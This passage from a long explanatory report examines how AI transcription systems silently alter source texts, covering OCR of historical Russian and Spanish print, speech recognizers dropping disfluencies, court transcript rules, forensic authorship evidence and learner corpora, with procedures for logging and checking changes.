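Over-historicization is even harder to detect from the usual scores. The average page has about 143 words, so one obsolete letter barely changes its CER. GPT-4o inserted obsolete letters in 59% of files. In one line it replaced the я in "десяти" ("ten") with an obsolete letter, then copied the я in the next word correctly. An English equivalent would be copying "public" as "publick". A reader who knows the book is old may take the inserted form as a sign of a careful transcript.

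The two papers seem to disagree about which model inserts the most. One attributes the problem mainly to OpenAI's models, especially GPT-4o, while the other calls Gemini-2.5-Flash the most aggressive. They use different units, and GPT-4o is missing from the table of insertions per document, so both statements could be true. The count for Gemini-2.5-Flash may also be too high because it includes ѵ, a letter that Levchenko's own detailed prompts tell the model to preserve. Before using an insertion rate, an archive has to decide which letters were obsolete when its documents were printed.

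All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The Berrutti study, from July 2026, tested more recent models, but only ones that could run locally, because the archive is sensitive. Chincholikar and colleagues tested newer commercial models, but on Sanskrit manuscripts, which the models read too badly for the results to show much about spelling. An archive can reuse Levchenko's measures with a current model, but her percentages may no longer apply.

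### Why models both modernize and add older forms

Levchenko traces both faults to training data. Editors in the 20th century reprinted older Russian literature in modern spelling, and digital collections followed them, so the data includes few texts in the original spelling, which would explain why models modernize spelling. The old letters that do appear come from many centuries, without labels linking them to their periods. A model could then learn to associate ѧ with old text without learning that an 18th-century printer wouldn't have used it.

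The evidence for modernization is weaker than her term "modernization trap" suggests. If models treated ѣ as a mistake, they should usually have replaced it with today's е. OpenAI's models made this replacement most often, in 2.3% to 6.1% of cases. That rate is enough to damage a study of spelling, but it doesn't show that the models failed to recognize ѣ as a legitimate letter.

The models replace ї with і much more often, but this change is harder to interpret. Levchenko describes it as a correction to contemporary spelling, but the 1918 reform also abolished і, so a fully modernized text would have и. The models may have been following 19th-century spelling, or they may have misread the letter, since ї and і differ only in the number of dots. Levchenko argues that the models must have seen ї because they replaced it instead of leaving a gap, but a misreading would also produce a replacement.

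Some other losses look purely visual. Printers often set ъ slightly above the line, and Claude models wrote it as a capital in 16.5% to 18.4% of cases. The models preserved 68% to 73% of ъ overall. If Levchenko counts a wrong capital as a loss, capitals account for more than half of Claude's losses on that letter. Several models also confused т with ш, which look alike in this typeface. These errors lower a fidelity score without modernizing the text.

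The training-data explanation works better for over-historicization. The models put ѧ where a Church Slavonic text would have it, for example in the endings of reflexive verbs, and smudges and worn type can't explain such a regular pattern. But the missing date labels can't be the whole cause, because some models hardly ever inserted obsolete letters. Gemini-2.5-Pro inserted 0.02 per document and Gemini-2.5-Flash 1.06, although both come from Google.

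Levchenko goes further, claiming that without dates in their training data, models can't learn to place old letters in the right period, even when a prompt gives the date. Her own prompt test is evidence against so strong a claim. The Russian prompt that described the period and its letters clearly improved the preservation of legitimate letters. Insertions also fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, though a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.200). She had no access to the training data and acknowledges that she partly inferred the link to it.

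Under one of her proposals, researchers could test the idea properly by training one copy of a model further on historical texts labelled with their year of publication, and a second copy on the same texts without the labels. If the second copy inserted more obsolete letters, missing dates would be part of the cause.

### Invented names and unreadable patches

A VLM can also produce words that have no connection with the page. In the Berrutti documents, several models wrote plausible words for a patch with no readable text, although their instructions were to write "[ilegible]". In lists of names, some models added names that weren't there. Others replaced a person's name or a country with a different one, mostly where the print was clear.

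These errors hardly affect the usual scores. Changing "Juan" to "José" takes three substitutions, which add 0.15 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page. But the change may send an investigator after the wrong person. *When Low CER is Not Enough* therefore proposes marking names, dates and identifiers in the reference transcript and scoring them separately.

In the study, different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch, so a human needs to check the image wherever transcripts disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because models with similar priors may correct the same misspelling in the same way.

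### Whether to post-correct

Post-correction is a second pass in which a model repairs an existing transcript. It would help archives, many of which hold millions of pages of poor OCR and can't afford to process them all again. But a model given only the transcript can't reliably distinguish odd spellings in the original from OCR errors.

Given the misread version of the invented line, with "pnblick" and "rnoney", a text-only corrector might return the tidied version, with "received" and "public". This would fix the software's mistakes but also remove the writer's misspelling and a period spelling, and the CER would stay at 6.4%.

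Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Post-correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models*, carried out an early large test of this approach. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on eight sets of transcripts without page images. Each model's score depended on how similar the text was to the reference transcript before and after correction:

> improvement = (similarity after − similarity before) / similarity before

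Most scores were negative. The models did the least harm to the noisiest transcripts and often spoiled text that was almost correct. Some of the prompts asked the model to correct "spelling and grammar", which could lead it to change errors in the source itself. But a prompt that limited the task to mistakes introduced by the OCR software still did more harm than good. When Boros and colleagues read about 2,500 of the results, they found many cases where the models had invented or paraphrased text.

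Those models are now obsolete, and later text-only studies have had mixed results. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) cites one that found notable gains on historical English but at best a marginal gain on historical Finnish. In Levchenko's experiments, text-only correction consistently made the Russian transcripts worse. Giving the model the page image as well worked no better than having it transcribe the page from scratch. She suspects that models trained for conversation write a fluent new text when they should make a few small edits. She doesn't give error rates for these tests, so it's unclear how much worse the transcripts became.

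Greif and colleagues had more success with images. They took 30 pages from German city directories of 1754 to 1870, transcribed them with a Transkribus model called Print M1, and gave both the transcript and the image to a VLM. They scored the results twice, once with almost everything counted and once without capitals, punctuation or any character outside the basic English set:

| Method | CER, almost everything counted | CER, simplified text |
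|---|---|---|
| Print M1 alone | 4.95% | 3.67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the image | 2.08% | 1.27% |
| Print M1, then Gemini with the image | 1.91% | 0.84% |
| GPT-4o, from the image | 7.19% | 6.31% |
| Print M1, then GPT-4o with the image | 2.17% | 1.00% |

The fall from 3.67% to 0.84% is the most impressive result but the least informative about exact copying. The simplified score ignores ä, ö, ü and ß, and would ignore a long s too. Some of the improvement is also unrelated to spelling, because Print M1 had transcribed strips of neighbouring pages in three of the ten directories and the VLM removed that text.

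When almost everything was counted, Gemini's post-correction was only slightly better than its direct transcription, and worse for two of the directories. This is close to Levchenko's finding. GPT-4o gained much more from post-correction, and combining it with Print M1 gave a better result than either alone, perhaps because the two made different errors. Giving a model its own earlier transcript brought no notable improvement. Post-correction therefore seems most useful when the first transcript comes from a different system and the corrector can see the page.

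None of these scores separates a repaired OCR error from a repaired misspelling in the source. Work on Spanish newspapers comes closer to making that distinction. Narbona and Ros, in *Beyond Traditional OCR*, draw on the Historical Ink project, which catalogued spelling differences between older and present-day Spanish:

| Older form | Today's form | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| fué | fue | Accent |
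| mui | muy | i and y |
| jente | gente | j and g |
| gravado | grabado | v and b |

The project classifies differences such as accents as surface features of the period, not errors. A corrector can use a catalogue like this as a list of changes it mustn't make, but it still needs the image to tell whether the accent in "fué" is on the page or the software misread a speck of dirt.

Narbona and Ros's prompts also show how easily instructions can contradict each other. In one, they tell the model to keep forms such as "fué" and "dió", and then to focus on "fixing spelling and obvious OCR mistakes". In another, they forbid modernizing the Spanish but ask for corrected spelling and punctuation. A model following the second prompt could keep "fué" and still repair a printer's error. Narbona and Ros report that transcribing directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower error rates than a complicated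 pipeline that merged several systems' output. But they compared the two on six representative pages, and a low error rate doesn't show what happened to the few misprints on those pages.

If the page images are available, the evidence favours transcribing them again with a good current system over correcting old OCR text. If an archive does correct the old text, it should give the model the page image and ask it to change only what disagrees with the page. If the images are gone, the archive can still make a corrected version for searching, as long as it keeps the uncorrected transcript as the main text.

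### Recording what was changed

An archive should save the first transcript before any person or program corrects it, because running the system again later may not reproduce it. Levchenko notes that companies keep updating their commercial models and that a model's output can vary between runs. The record for each batch should therefore include the model's exact version, the date, the prompt, and whether the model received pages or lines.

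The archive also needs to record changes made by ordinary software. In the Spanish project, a clean-up program removes library stamps, decorative symbols and numbers that look like page or catalogue numbers. The program could also delete a number the newspaper printed. The archive should record even harmless changes. Vesalainen and colleagues, for example, state that they reduced every kind of dash to a plain hyphen, so a later reader knows not to draw conclusions from the hyphens.

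File-comparison software can list each difference between the first transcript and the corrected one. Someone then has to look at the image and decide on each change. For the invented line, the record could look like this:

| First transcript | Proposed correction | On the page | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| recieved | received | recieved | Reject; the error is the writer's |
| pnblick | public | publick | Change to "publick" |
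| rnoney | money | money | Accept |

The middle row shows why a choice between accepting and rejecting a correction isn't enough. The corrector identified "pnblick" as a misreading, but its replacement was also wrong.

This list covers only the second pass, so it misses anything the first system had already corrected. The archive should therefore label the transcript with how it was made, for example "machine transcript, corrections checked against the image, remaining text unchecked". A linguist who finds no misspellings will then know to check the page before concluding that the writer made none.

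## Recorded speech and documents used as evidence

Transcribing a recording involves deciding which sounds to write down, rather than preserving spelling. A full verbatim transcript includes every "um", repeated word and abandoned sentence, while a clean verbatim transcript leaves them out. Neither style allows the transcriber to correct the speaker's grammar.

### Full and clean verbatim

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness what she saw, and she gives this invented answer:

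| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full verbatim | He had the-- um, I seen him by the back door about nine. |
| Clean verbatim | I seen him by the back door about nine. |
| Corrected grammar | I saw him by the back door about nine. |

A court needs a transcript to keep "I seen", because those are the witness's words, but it can usually do without an "um". A false start such as "He had the" is harder to judge. The witness might have been about to say "He had the keys", and the other side may want to ask her about it.

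A clinician assessing her speech needs the full version, preferably with the length of each pause. Fillers such as "um" can indicate how hard a speaker is working to plan a sentence. *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) cites earlier work in which measures of timing alone distinguished four types of aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage, with an F1 of 81.6 out of 100.

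A newspaper would probably change a witness's "I seen" to "I saw." An editor who dislikes the original wording can paraphrase the witness, but shouldn't put "I saw" inside quotation marks.

An agent told only to "transcribe the interview" could reasonably produce either of the first two versions. The person assigning the work should therefore say what to do with fillers, repetitions, false starts and sounds such as laughter. Without such instructions, speech recognizers usually produce the clean version.

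### Why speech recognizers leave words out

OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, on 680,000 hours of audio paired with existing text. People who write captions and transcripts often leave out hesitations, so a model trained on their work learns to do the same. Other transcripts in the training data keep the hesitations, and the data doesn't specify which style the model should use.

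In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained copies of a medium-sized Whisper model on different mixtures of full and clean transcripts. When full transcripts made up between about 15% and 85% of the mixture, the models wrote down some disfluencies (fillers, repetitions, cut-off words and false starts) and dropped others unpredictably. With 10% full transcripts, the F1 for disfluencies was only 2%. The researchers then tagged each training example with its style, which kept F1 at around 80% whatever the mixture and let users choose the style.

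Whisper also seems to detect many of the hesitations it leaves out. In another test, the researchers left the model's 764 million parameters unchanged and trained only 27 new vocabulary entries, including the style tags. F1 rose from 12.0% to 53.0% in English and from 10.3% to 78.9% in German. Such large gains would be unlikely if the rest of the model had discarded the sounds.

This resembles the language prior that makes vision-language models correct misspellings, but the cause is more specific. The model has learned from its training transcripts a house style that omits things people say.

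The conflict between styles also makes the output less stable. Wagner and colleagues had Whisper generate ten candidate transcripts for each clip and compared the two that differed most. Those two typically differed by 15.1% of their characters for meeting speech with disfluencies, but didn't differ at all for clearly read audiobooks. Running the same recording twice under different settings may therefore produce two different accounts of what a hesitant witness said.

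### How many fillers and repetitions disappear

Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, counted the fillers missing from transcripts by Qwen3-ASR, a recent speech recognizer. Human transcribers had marked 3,067 instances of "uh" and "um" in 16 recorded meetings from the AMI corpus, a standard research collection. Qwen3-ASR kept 201 of them, or 6.6%. It kept 22.9% of the fillers in an easier set, for which one speaker had read conversational transcripts aloud.

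Only 15 of the 216 fillers that Qwen3-ASR wrote in the meeting transcripts were wrong, so an "um" in such a transcript is good evidence that the speaker said it. A smooth sentence, however, is almost no evidence that the speaker spoke smoothly.

Other recognizers keep much more. Wagner and colleagues compared several on English recordings of the easier, read-aloud kind. These are F1 scores in percent:

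| System | All disfluencies | Fillers | Repetitions | Cut-off words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 12.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Canary-1B | 19.9 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| CrisperWhisper | 73.2 | 81.7 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 85.8 | 92.5 | 84.8 | 17.0 |
| Reverb | 86.3 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| Whisper retrained with style tags | 90.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 43.2 |

The researchers developed both CrisperWhisper and the retrained Whisper, so an independent test would be useful. The scores for cut-off words make some systems look worse than they are, because a system got credit only if it put a hyphen after the fragment. CrisperWhisper wrote something at 73.2% of the places where a speaker cut off a word, but never added the hyphen.

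Results also vary by measure and language. According to *Beyond WER* (2026), Amann and colleagues found that Whisper correctly transcribed 56% of disfluent words, far higher than its filler score here. *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that fillers, repeated phrases and broken syllables often remained in transcripts of Bengali, Hindi and Marathi conversations produced by Whisper and an Indian speech recognizer, so a user who needs a clean transcript can't count on getting one either.

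The usual word error rate hides most of this. Wagner and colleagues took full transcripts of the AMI meetings made by people and had GPT-4o turn them into clean ones, so that both versions had the same content words. The two still differed by 12.1% WER. To separate style from content in a recognizer's score, the researchers used this formula:

> style mismatch = WER − share of content words lost

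By this measure, about 60% of Whisper's reported word error rate on the AMI meetings came from style. That figure may be too high, because the measure counts words the recognizer invents as style when they raise the error rate without removing any content word. Invented words matter a great deal when a transcript is used as evidence. Wagner and colleagues cite a study of interviews with healthy speakers and people with aphasia, in which roughly 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented content.

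### Getting the missing words back

Developers can restore disfluencies by training a recognizer further on full transcripts. CrisperWhisper, from 2024, was an early example. On the AMI meetings, it reduced Whisper's WER from 16.82% to 9.72%, and the rate that its developers used to measure omitted words fell from 11.77% to 2.26%. If those omissions are part of the WER, as they normally would be, the remaining errors actually increased:

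> before: 16.82 − 11.77 = 5.05 points
>
> after: 9.72 − 2.26 = 7.46 points

So a recognizer that captures more hesitations may transcribe other words slightly less accurately. Kim's method, UMAI, avoids this by leaving the recognizer and its words unchanged. It uses numbers recorded inside Qwen3-ASR during transcription to estimate where a filler is missing, then inserts a tag such as [um]. Deleting the tags restores the original output.

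On the AMI meetings, this raised the share of spoken fillers that appeared in the transcript from 6.6% to 74.0% and took 14% more processing time. About one filler in fifteen was wrong. In a small sample of errors, most of the clearly wrong fillers were an "uh" placed next to "a" or "the", which can sound much like "uh". UMAI doesn't restore repetitions or false starts, so it would restore the "um" in the witness's answer but not "He had the".

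An organization that already has reliable clean transcripts can use them to produce verbatim ones. Wagner and colleagues trained a model to take a recording and its clean transcript, copy the words and add the disfluencies it detects in the audio. They tested it on meetings with technical terms and names that a recognizer would probably miss. The model got 6.8% of those rare words right from the audio alone and 96.1% with the clean transcript.

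Both methods need the audio. An agent that has only a clean transcript can't turn it into a full verbatim one, although it could easily produce a convincing imitation by inventing "ums". That would be the spoken equivalent of over-historicization.

### Dialect grammar

Speech recognizers and human transcribers also change a speaker's grammar, which can alter the meaning more than dropping an "um" does. In African American English, "he be at the store" means he is often there. A transcriber who writes "he is at the store" changes a statement about the man's habits into one about where he is now.

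*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared six transcripts of about ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Linguists made one for a research corpus. Professional transcribers made three, two from the company Rev and one from Amberscript. Rev's own speech recognizer and Whisper produced the other two. Most of the researchers worked for Rev.

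The human transcripts differed from one another by 10% to 20% WER, even though the professionals had all been asked for verbatim transcripts. In automated tests, choices about fillers, restarts and repetitions explained the largest share of the disagreement, followed by dialect grammar. Whisper differed from the other transcripts mainly in how it handled fillers, restarts and repetitions. Dialect grammar accounted for an especially large share of the differences between Rev's recognizer and the linguists' transcript.

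Heuser and colleagues suggest that Rev's style guide may have caused this. Under the guide, transcribers must follow English grammar conventions while "maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which they could take as permission to standardize dialect. Rev trained its recognizer on transcripts made under the same guide, and the recognizer's output was closest to the work of Rev's human transcribers. The researchers didn't test whether a clearer guide would change the results.

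A recognizer can also mishear a dialect. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found that two common pronunciation features, dropping a consonant from the end of a cluster and saying "-in" for "-ing", significantly affected recognition errors. A reviewer can spot many of these errors because the sentence stops making sense, but it is harder to spot where the recognizer has standardized the speaker's grammar, because a sentence like "I saw him" reads normally.

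### What court rules allow a transcriber to change

US federal courts require transcripts that fall between full and clean verbatim. The Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* tells transcribers to keep grammatical errors, misstatements, changes of thought and badly constructed sentences as spoken. Transcribers normally leave out false starts, stutters and "uhms and ahs" for readability, but must include them whenever omitting them could change a statement's meaning.

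Under this rule, a transcriber would keep "I seen" and probably omit "um". It's unclear whether to keep "He had the", because the guide excludes most false starts but includes changes of thought, and this could be either. A transcriber who can't tell whether the words matter should keep them, since readers can skip extra words but can't recover omitted ones.

The guide also requires standard spelling and punctuation. This doesn't conflict with exact copying, because the transcriber has to decide how to spell and punctuate spoken words. Even material that a judge orders struck from the record has to stay in the transcript, along with the order. Transcribers may write "inaudible" only where they can't possibly make out the words.

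New Mexico's regulator has left more room for disagreement. A court reporter there had prepared a full transcript of a deposition, which is testimony given under oath outside court. The firm that hired the reporter then edited the transcript and sent it out under the reporter's signature. This was one of the changes:

| Reporter's version | Firm's version |
|---|---|
| Q. Were you able to work at all -- | Q. Were you able to work at all while you were doing that? |
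| A. Huh-uh. | A. No. |
| Q. -- while you were doing that -- no? | |

In the reporter's version, the witness answers before the lawyer has finished the question, but the firm's version has the witness answering a complete question that nobody had asked in that form. The firm also changed nods to "Yes".

In *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001), the Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings declined to endorse either practice in general. But it warned that combining questions can misrepresent what a witness knew and said, and it prohibited material changes that would harm any party. It also gave the reporter the final say before certifying the transcript. A firm that altered the text after that would breach the board's code of ethics.

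Private companies add their own rules. *Clean Verbatim*, a guide from Filevine, which sells deposition services, calls for full verbatim for the witness and clean verbatim for lawyers and everyone else. In *Sentence Structure*, Filevine tells transcribers to keep a misspoken word, such as "arthritic" for "arthritis", and add [sic]. In Law360 Canada's *One more huge misconception about court transcriptionists*, a Canadian court transcriptionist describes transcribing speech as heard but keeping only a few "umms" when a speaker uses too many. An agent preparing a legal transcript therefore needs the rules of the particular court or company, because "verbatim" alone doesn't specify how to handle a witness's false start.

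### AI-made court transcripts since 2025

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), a US professional body, accepts AI as a supplementary tool but opposes using it to replace certified human reporters. Its board adopted this position on February 24, 2026, according to The JCR's *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026). The statement, now in NCRA's *Policies and Procedures Manual*, covers creating, preserving and certifying the official record. NCRA has an interest in the outcome because its members would lose work to automated transcription, but its concern about accuracy is consistent with the studies of speech recognizers.

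An Indiana case shows how a machine's errors might get past a human. On July 23, 2026, Judge Paul Felix of the state's Court of Appeals wrote in a footnote that generative AI may have helped to prepare a trial transcript. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) quotes several of the errors. The transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court. It also credited the bailiff with an objection that presumably came from the defendant. The Court of Appeals was still able to review the case, in which the defendant had received a 40-year sentence.

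The judge inferred from the type of errors that AI had been used. The headline of 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* is more definite about this than his footnote. Whatever the cause, the record would have been wrong even if every word in those passages had been right, because a transcript also has to identify who spoke. Speech recognizers can have trouble identifying speakers. In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), about 2% of the labels an untuned Whisper model assigned weren't in the agreed set, including names such as "[Judith]".

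Some court administrators want to use speech recognition more. North Dakota's court administrator proposed recording all proceedings from January 2026, and speech recognition could then produce the transcripts, Government Technology reports. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice will study whether its in-house system, Justice Transcribe, can produce Crown Court transcripts to the required accuracy at lower cost. The courts service had already piloted transcription software for judges in immigration and asylum cases and called the early findings encouraging, according to the Law Gazette.

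In Minnesota, the *MN Human Oversight bill draft* would prohibit AI-made official records unless the state's supreme court had adopted rules for human oversight. If an AI transcript differed from a human-verified record, the human-verified record would prevail. In Congress, the *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (2026), a March 2026 bill from Rep. Hageman's office, would set up a task force to examine speech recognition and the right to an accurate court record.

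How much human verification helps depends on whether the reviewer listens to the recording. A reviewer who only reads the AI's transcript will be suspicious of an objection attributed to the bailiff, but will miss the error in "I saw him by the back door" because the sentence is plausible.

### Misspellings as evidence of authorship

Errors in written evidence may help to show who wrote a document. Investigators compare an anonymous letter with texts a suspect is known to have written and look for shared habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing. A shared habit is most useful if few other people have it.

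The Unabomber case is a well-documented example. In 1995, *The Washington Post* published a long essay by an anonymous bomber who had been attacking people in the United States since 1978. David Kaczynski thought it resembled his brother Ted's writing and gave the FBI some of Ted's letters and papers. The essay contained "you can't eat your cake and have it too", which reverses the usual order of the saying, and Ted had used the same order in a letter. Investigators also noticed less common spellings, such as "wilfully" for the usual American "willfully".

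The FBI used the comparison of the texts to help obtain a search warrant for Kaczynski's cabin in 1996. The search produced much stronger evidence, including a bomb, and he pleaded guilty in 1998, so his conviction did not have to rest on the language comparison.

A transcriber who silently standardized the essay might have changed both the saying and the spelling. The damage can be worse than a lost clue, as a simple calculation shows. The weight of a feature is

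> likelihood ratio = P(feature if the suspect wrote the text) / P(feature if someone else did)

Suppose a suspect writes "definately" 80% of the time, and other possible authors write it 5% of the time. Finding "definately" in an anonymous letter gives a ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, in favour of the suspect's authorship. If an AI agent changes the word to "definitely" and the analyst believes the copy is exact, the analyst will use the rates for "definitely" instead, which are 20% for the suspect and 95% for the others. The ratio becomes 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the letter counts against the suspect's authorship by a factor of nearly five.

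These numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get because an analyst has to know how common an error is among people who could plausibly have written the text. Multiplying the ratios for several errors is also risky, because poor spellers tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the errors aren't independent evidence. A writer may also fake errors or imitate someone else's.

AI transcripts can also create false similarities. If an agent transcribes both the anonymous letter and the suspect's letters, it may leave its own preferences for commas, capitals or spelling in all of them. An analyst could mistake the agent's habits for the author's. For such comparisons, the analyst should work from images of the documents and use transcripts only to search them. Names need the same care, since models reading the Uruguayan archive sometimes replaced one person's name with another.

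### When a transcript stands in for the original

Under Rule 1002 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who wants to prove what a document or recording contains generally has to produce the original. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate instead, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.

A photocopy or an exact copy of an audio file counts as a duplicate because the process reproduces the original accurately. The advisory committee's notes on the rules exclude copies made by hand or by typing, since people make mistakes when they copy text this way.

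An AI transcript is harder to classify. The definition of a duplicate includes copies made by an electronic process, but the process has to reproduce the original accurately, and the committee had in mind methods that virtually eliminate error. A model that may change "recieved" to "received" doesn't meet that description, so a lawyer should treat its output like a typed copy and have the original, or a scan of it, ready to produce.

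If the original is lost, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its content, as long as the party offering that evidence didn't lose or destroy the original in bad faith. A transcript may then be the best evidence left, in which case no one could detect any silent corrections in it. The rule for criminal cases in England and Wales is more flexible and lets a party prove a statement in a document with a copy authenticated in whatever way the court approves.

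When a party plays a recording at trial, US courts often let jurors follow a transcript but tell them that the recording is the evidence. If the transcript reads "I saw" and jurors hear "I seen", they should go by what they hear. By contrast, federal courts presume that the official transcript of the trial itself, once certified by the court reporter, is correct unless someone shows otherwise.

### A procedure for handling evidence

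The following steps suit an agent or a person who transcribes recordings or documents that may become evidence:

1. Save the original and don't alter it. Work from a copy. For a digital file, record a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file.
2. Write down the rules for the transcript before starting, including what to do with fillers, false starts, dialect, misspellings and passages that nobody can make out.
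3. Save the first machine transcript exactly as the system produced it, with the system's name and version, the settings and the date.
4. Have a person compare the transcript with the recording or page image, and save the result as a new version. Make any clean or modernized version from that one, under its own name.
5. Log every reading that someone changed or doubted, with its location in the original.
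6. When quoting from a transcript, cite the page and line or the timestamp, and say which version the quotation comes from.

A log for the witness's answer and an invented anonymous letter might look like this:

| Location | Machine transcript | Original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 00:14:05 | (nothing) | He had the-- um | Restored |
| Interview, 00:14:07 | I saw him | I seen him | Restored |
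| Interview, 00:14:09 | about nine | "nine" or "five" | Marked as uncertain; second listener to check |
| Letter, page 1, line 3 | definitely | definately | Restored |

The third entry matters most if the witness's account depends on the time. The person who checks it should listen to the recording before seeing the machine's version, because someone who has just read "nine" is more likely to hear that word. If two listeners still disagree, the transcript should record both readings.

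Automatic timestamps are accurate enough to find a passage but may not be to measure a pause. Wagner and colleagues found that the word boundaries they extracted from an unmodified Whisper model were off by an average of 568 milliseconds on disfluent speech, while two tools designed to align words with audio were off by 142 and 200 milliseconds. Timestamps can also be wrong where people talk over each other, so a reviewer should start listening a few seconds before the cited time.

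Keeping the original matters more than any other step, because people can redo the rest from it. When the Ministry of Justice announced its study, the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, asked for courts to keep audio recordings so that people could check the transcripts, the New Law Journal reports. The federal courts' guide requires the title page to state how the proceedings were recorded and how the transcript was produced. An agent's transcript should include the same information, for example "produced by speech recognition; witness's answers checked against the audio; lawyers' questions unchecked".

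## Student writing and language corpora

Teachers mark the errors in student writing, and linguists count them to learn which parts of a language people find hard. Both may now work from a transcript that an AI agent made. If the agent corrected some of the errors, the teacher gives credit for things the student didn't know, and the linguist's count is too low.

### How silent corrections change a count

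Suppose a corpus (a collection of texts for studying language) contains 50,000 words by learners of English. The learners had 500 occasions to put an -s on a verb, as in "she wants", and left it off 100 times. A transcriber silently restores 20 of the missing endings:

| | What the learners wrote | What the corpus contains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing endings | 100 | 80 |
| Correct endings | 400 | 420 |
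| Missing endings per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of verbs with the right ending | 80% | 84% |

The measured frequency of the error falls by a fifth. Someone using the corpus can't detect this, because the 20 restored endings look just like the 400 that the learners wrote.

If the original pages survive, a researcher can estimate how many errors the transcripts lost. Suppose the transcripts contain 80 errors, and a check of some pages against the originals shows that 40 of 50 errors were kept, or 80%. The true total is then about 80/0.80, or 100. But the estimate doesn't show which 20 or so errors are missing, so a linguist who wants to know which verbs students get wrong still has to go back to the pages.

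Comparisons between groups become less accurate if the transcriber corrects some writers more often than others. Suppose beginners make 100 errors and advanced learners make 80 in the same amount of text. The transcriber corrects 10% of the beginners' errors and 30% of the advanced learners', which leaves 90 and 56. The advanced learners made 20% fewer errors, but the researcher measures 38% fewer. A model could plausibly behave like this. Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the model's language prior, and the right word is easier to predict in the more fluent sentences that advanced learners write.

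### Keeping the learner's text and the correction apart

Many learner corpora store the learner's text and a proposed correction in separate layers. Linguists call the correction a target hypothesis, because nobody can be certain what the learner meant. An invented sentence shows the difficulty:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Learner's text | He go to the libary on Monday. |
| One possible correction | He went to the library on Monday. |
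| Another possible correction | He goes to the library on Mondays. |

The same sentence has two errors if the learner meant a single visit and three if the learner meant a weekly habit.

An agent should keep the learner's original text and the corrected text in separate layers. If it delivers only a corrected sentence, nobody can later propose a different reading of the original. If it writes "He go [went] to the libary", a program that counts words may count "went" as the learner's. With two layers, a researcher can search the corrected text for "library" and find where the learner wrote "libary", and software can list the errors by comparing the layers.

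That comparison depends on an exact first layer, so the agent should finish the copy before it proposes corrections. In the second layer, it should change as little as possible. If it wrote "On Monday, he visited the library", the sentence would be good English, but the comparison would show errors that the learner never made.

*VisCGEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built from 2,451 images of sentences handwritten by foreign learners of Chinese. Each image comes with the learner's text, a corrected text and the position of every character. One learner ended a sentence with 公回语言, which the annotators read as a mistake for 共同语言, "common language", so the sentence says that a common language is the most important thing. One system tested changed the phrase to 普通话, "Mandarin". A corpus that stored only that version would record the learner as saying that Mandarin is the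 most important thing.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a system should copy and correct in separate steps. They scored corrections with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. On individual characters, their best two-step system scored 32.6 out of 100, while GPT-4o, which produced the corrected sentence straight from the image, scored 11.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that over-correction partly explains GPT-4o's low score, but the comparison can't confirm this because they trained the two-step system on their own data and used GPT-4o without further training.

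### Characters that don't exist

Learners of Chinese sometimes write characters that don't exist, for example by getting one component wrong. Computers store each character as a number from a standard list called Unicode. These nonexistent characters have no number, so no copyist can type them. A model is likely to write the nearest real character instead, silently correcting the error.

Wang and colleagues put an "X" in place of each malformed character:

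| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Learner's text | 跑步带来给我X多好外 |
| Correction | 跑步给我带来挺多好处 |
| Meaning | Running has given me a lot of benefits. |

Here the X marks where the learner should have written 挺 ("quite"). The learner's last character, 外 ("outside"), is also wrong, but it stays as it is because it is a real character that looks like the right one, 处.

The corpus has about one malformed character for every seven sentences. Each is transcribed as "X", so the text shows how often learners wrote malformed characters but not what they got wrong. A researcher can check the errors in the images, because the corpus records where each character is. An agent doing similar work should also record the position of every X, and put its guess at the intended character only in the correction layer.

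A rarer symbol than X would be safer, because learners who forget a character may write its sound in Latin letters. One learner in this corpus wrote 眼jng for 眼睛 ("eyes"), leaving the i out of "jing", and an exact copy keeps "jng".

An OCR program from Baidu read the test sentences with a character error rate (CER) of only 1.79%, but its true error rate is probably higher. Wang and colleagues made the reference transcripts by running the same program on the images and having people correct its output. If the program repaired a learner's error and the annotators didn't notice, the test would count the repair as a correct reading.

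### A recognizer limited to a dictionary

Some older handwriting recognizers removed misspellings by design. Gold, Laarmann-Quante and Zesch wanted to enable automatic spelling feedback for German pupils (*Recognizing Learner Handwriting Retaining Orthographic Errors for Enabling Fine-Grained Error Feedback*, 2023). The existing FD-LEX corpus had about 5,600 scanned pages by fifth- and ninth-graders, but its transcribers had normalized the spelling, so the researchers transcribed 1,350 of the pages again with the errors intact.

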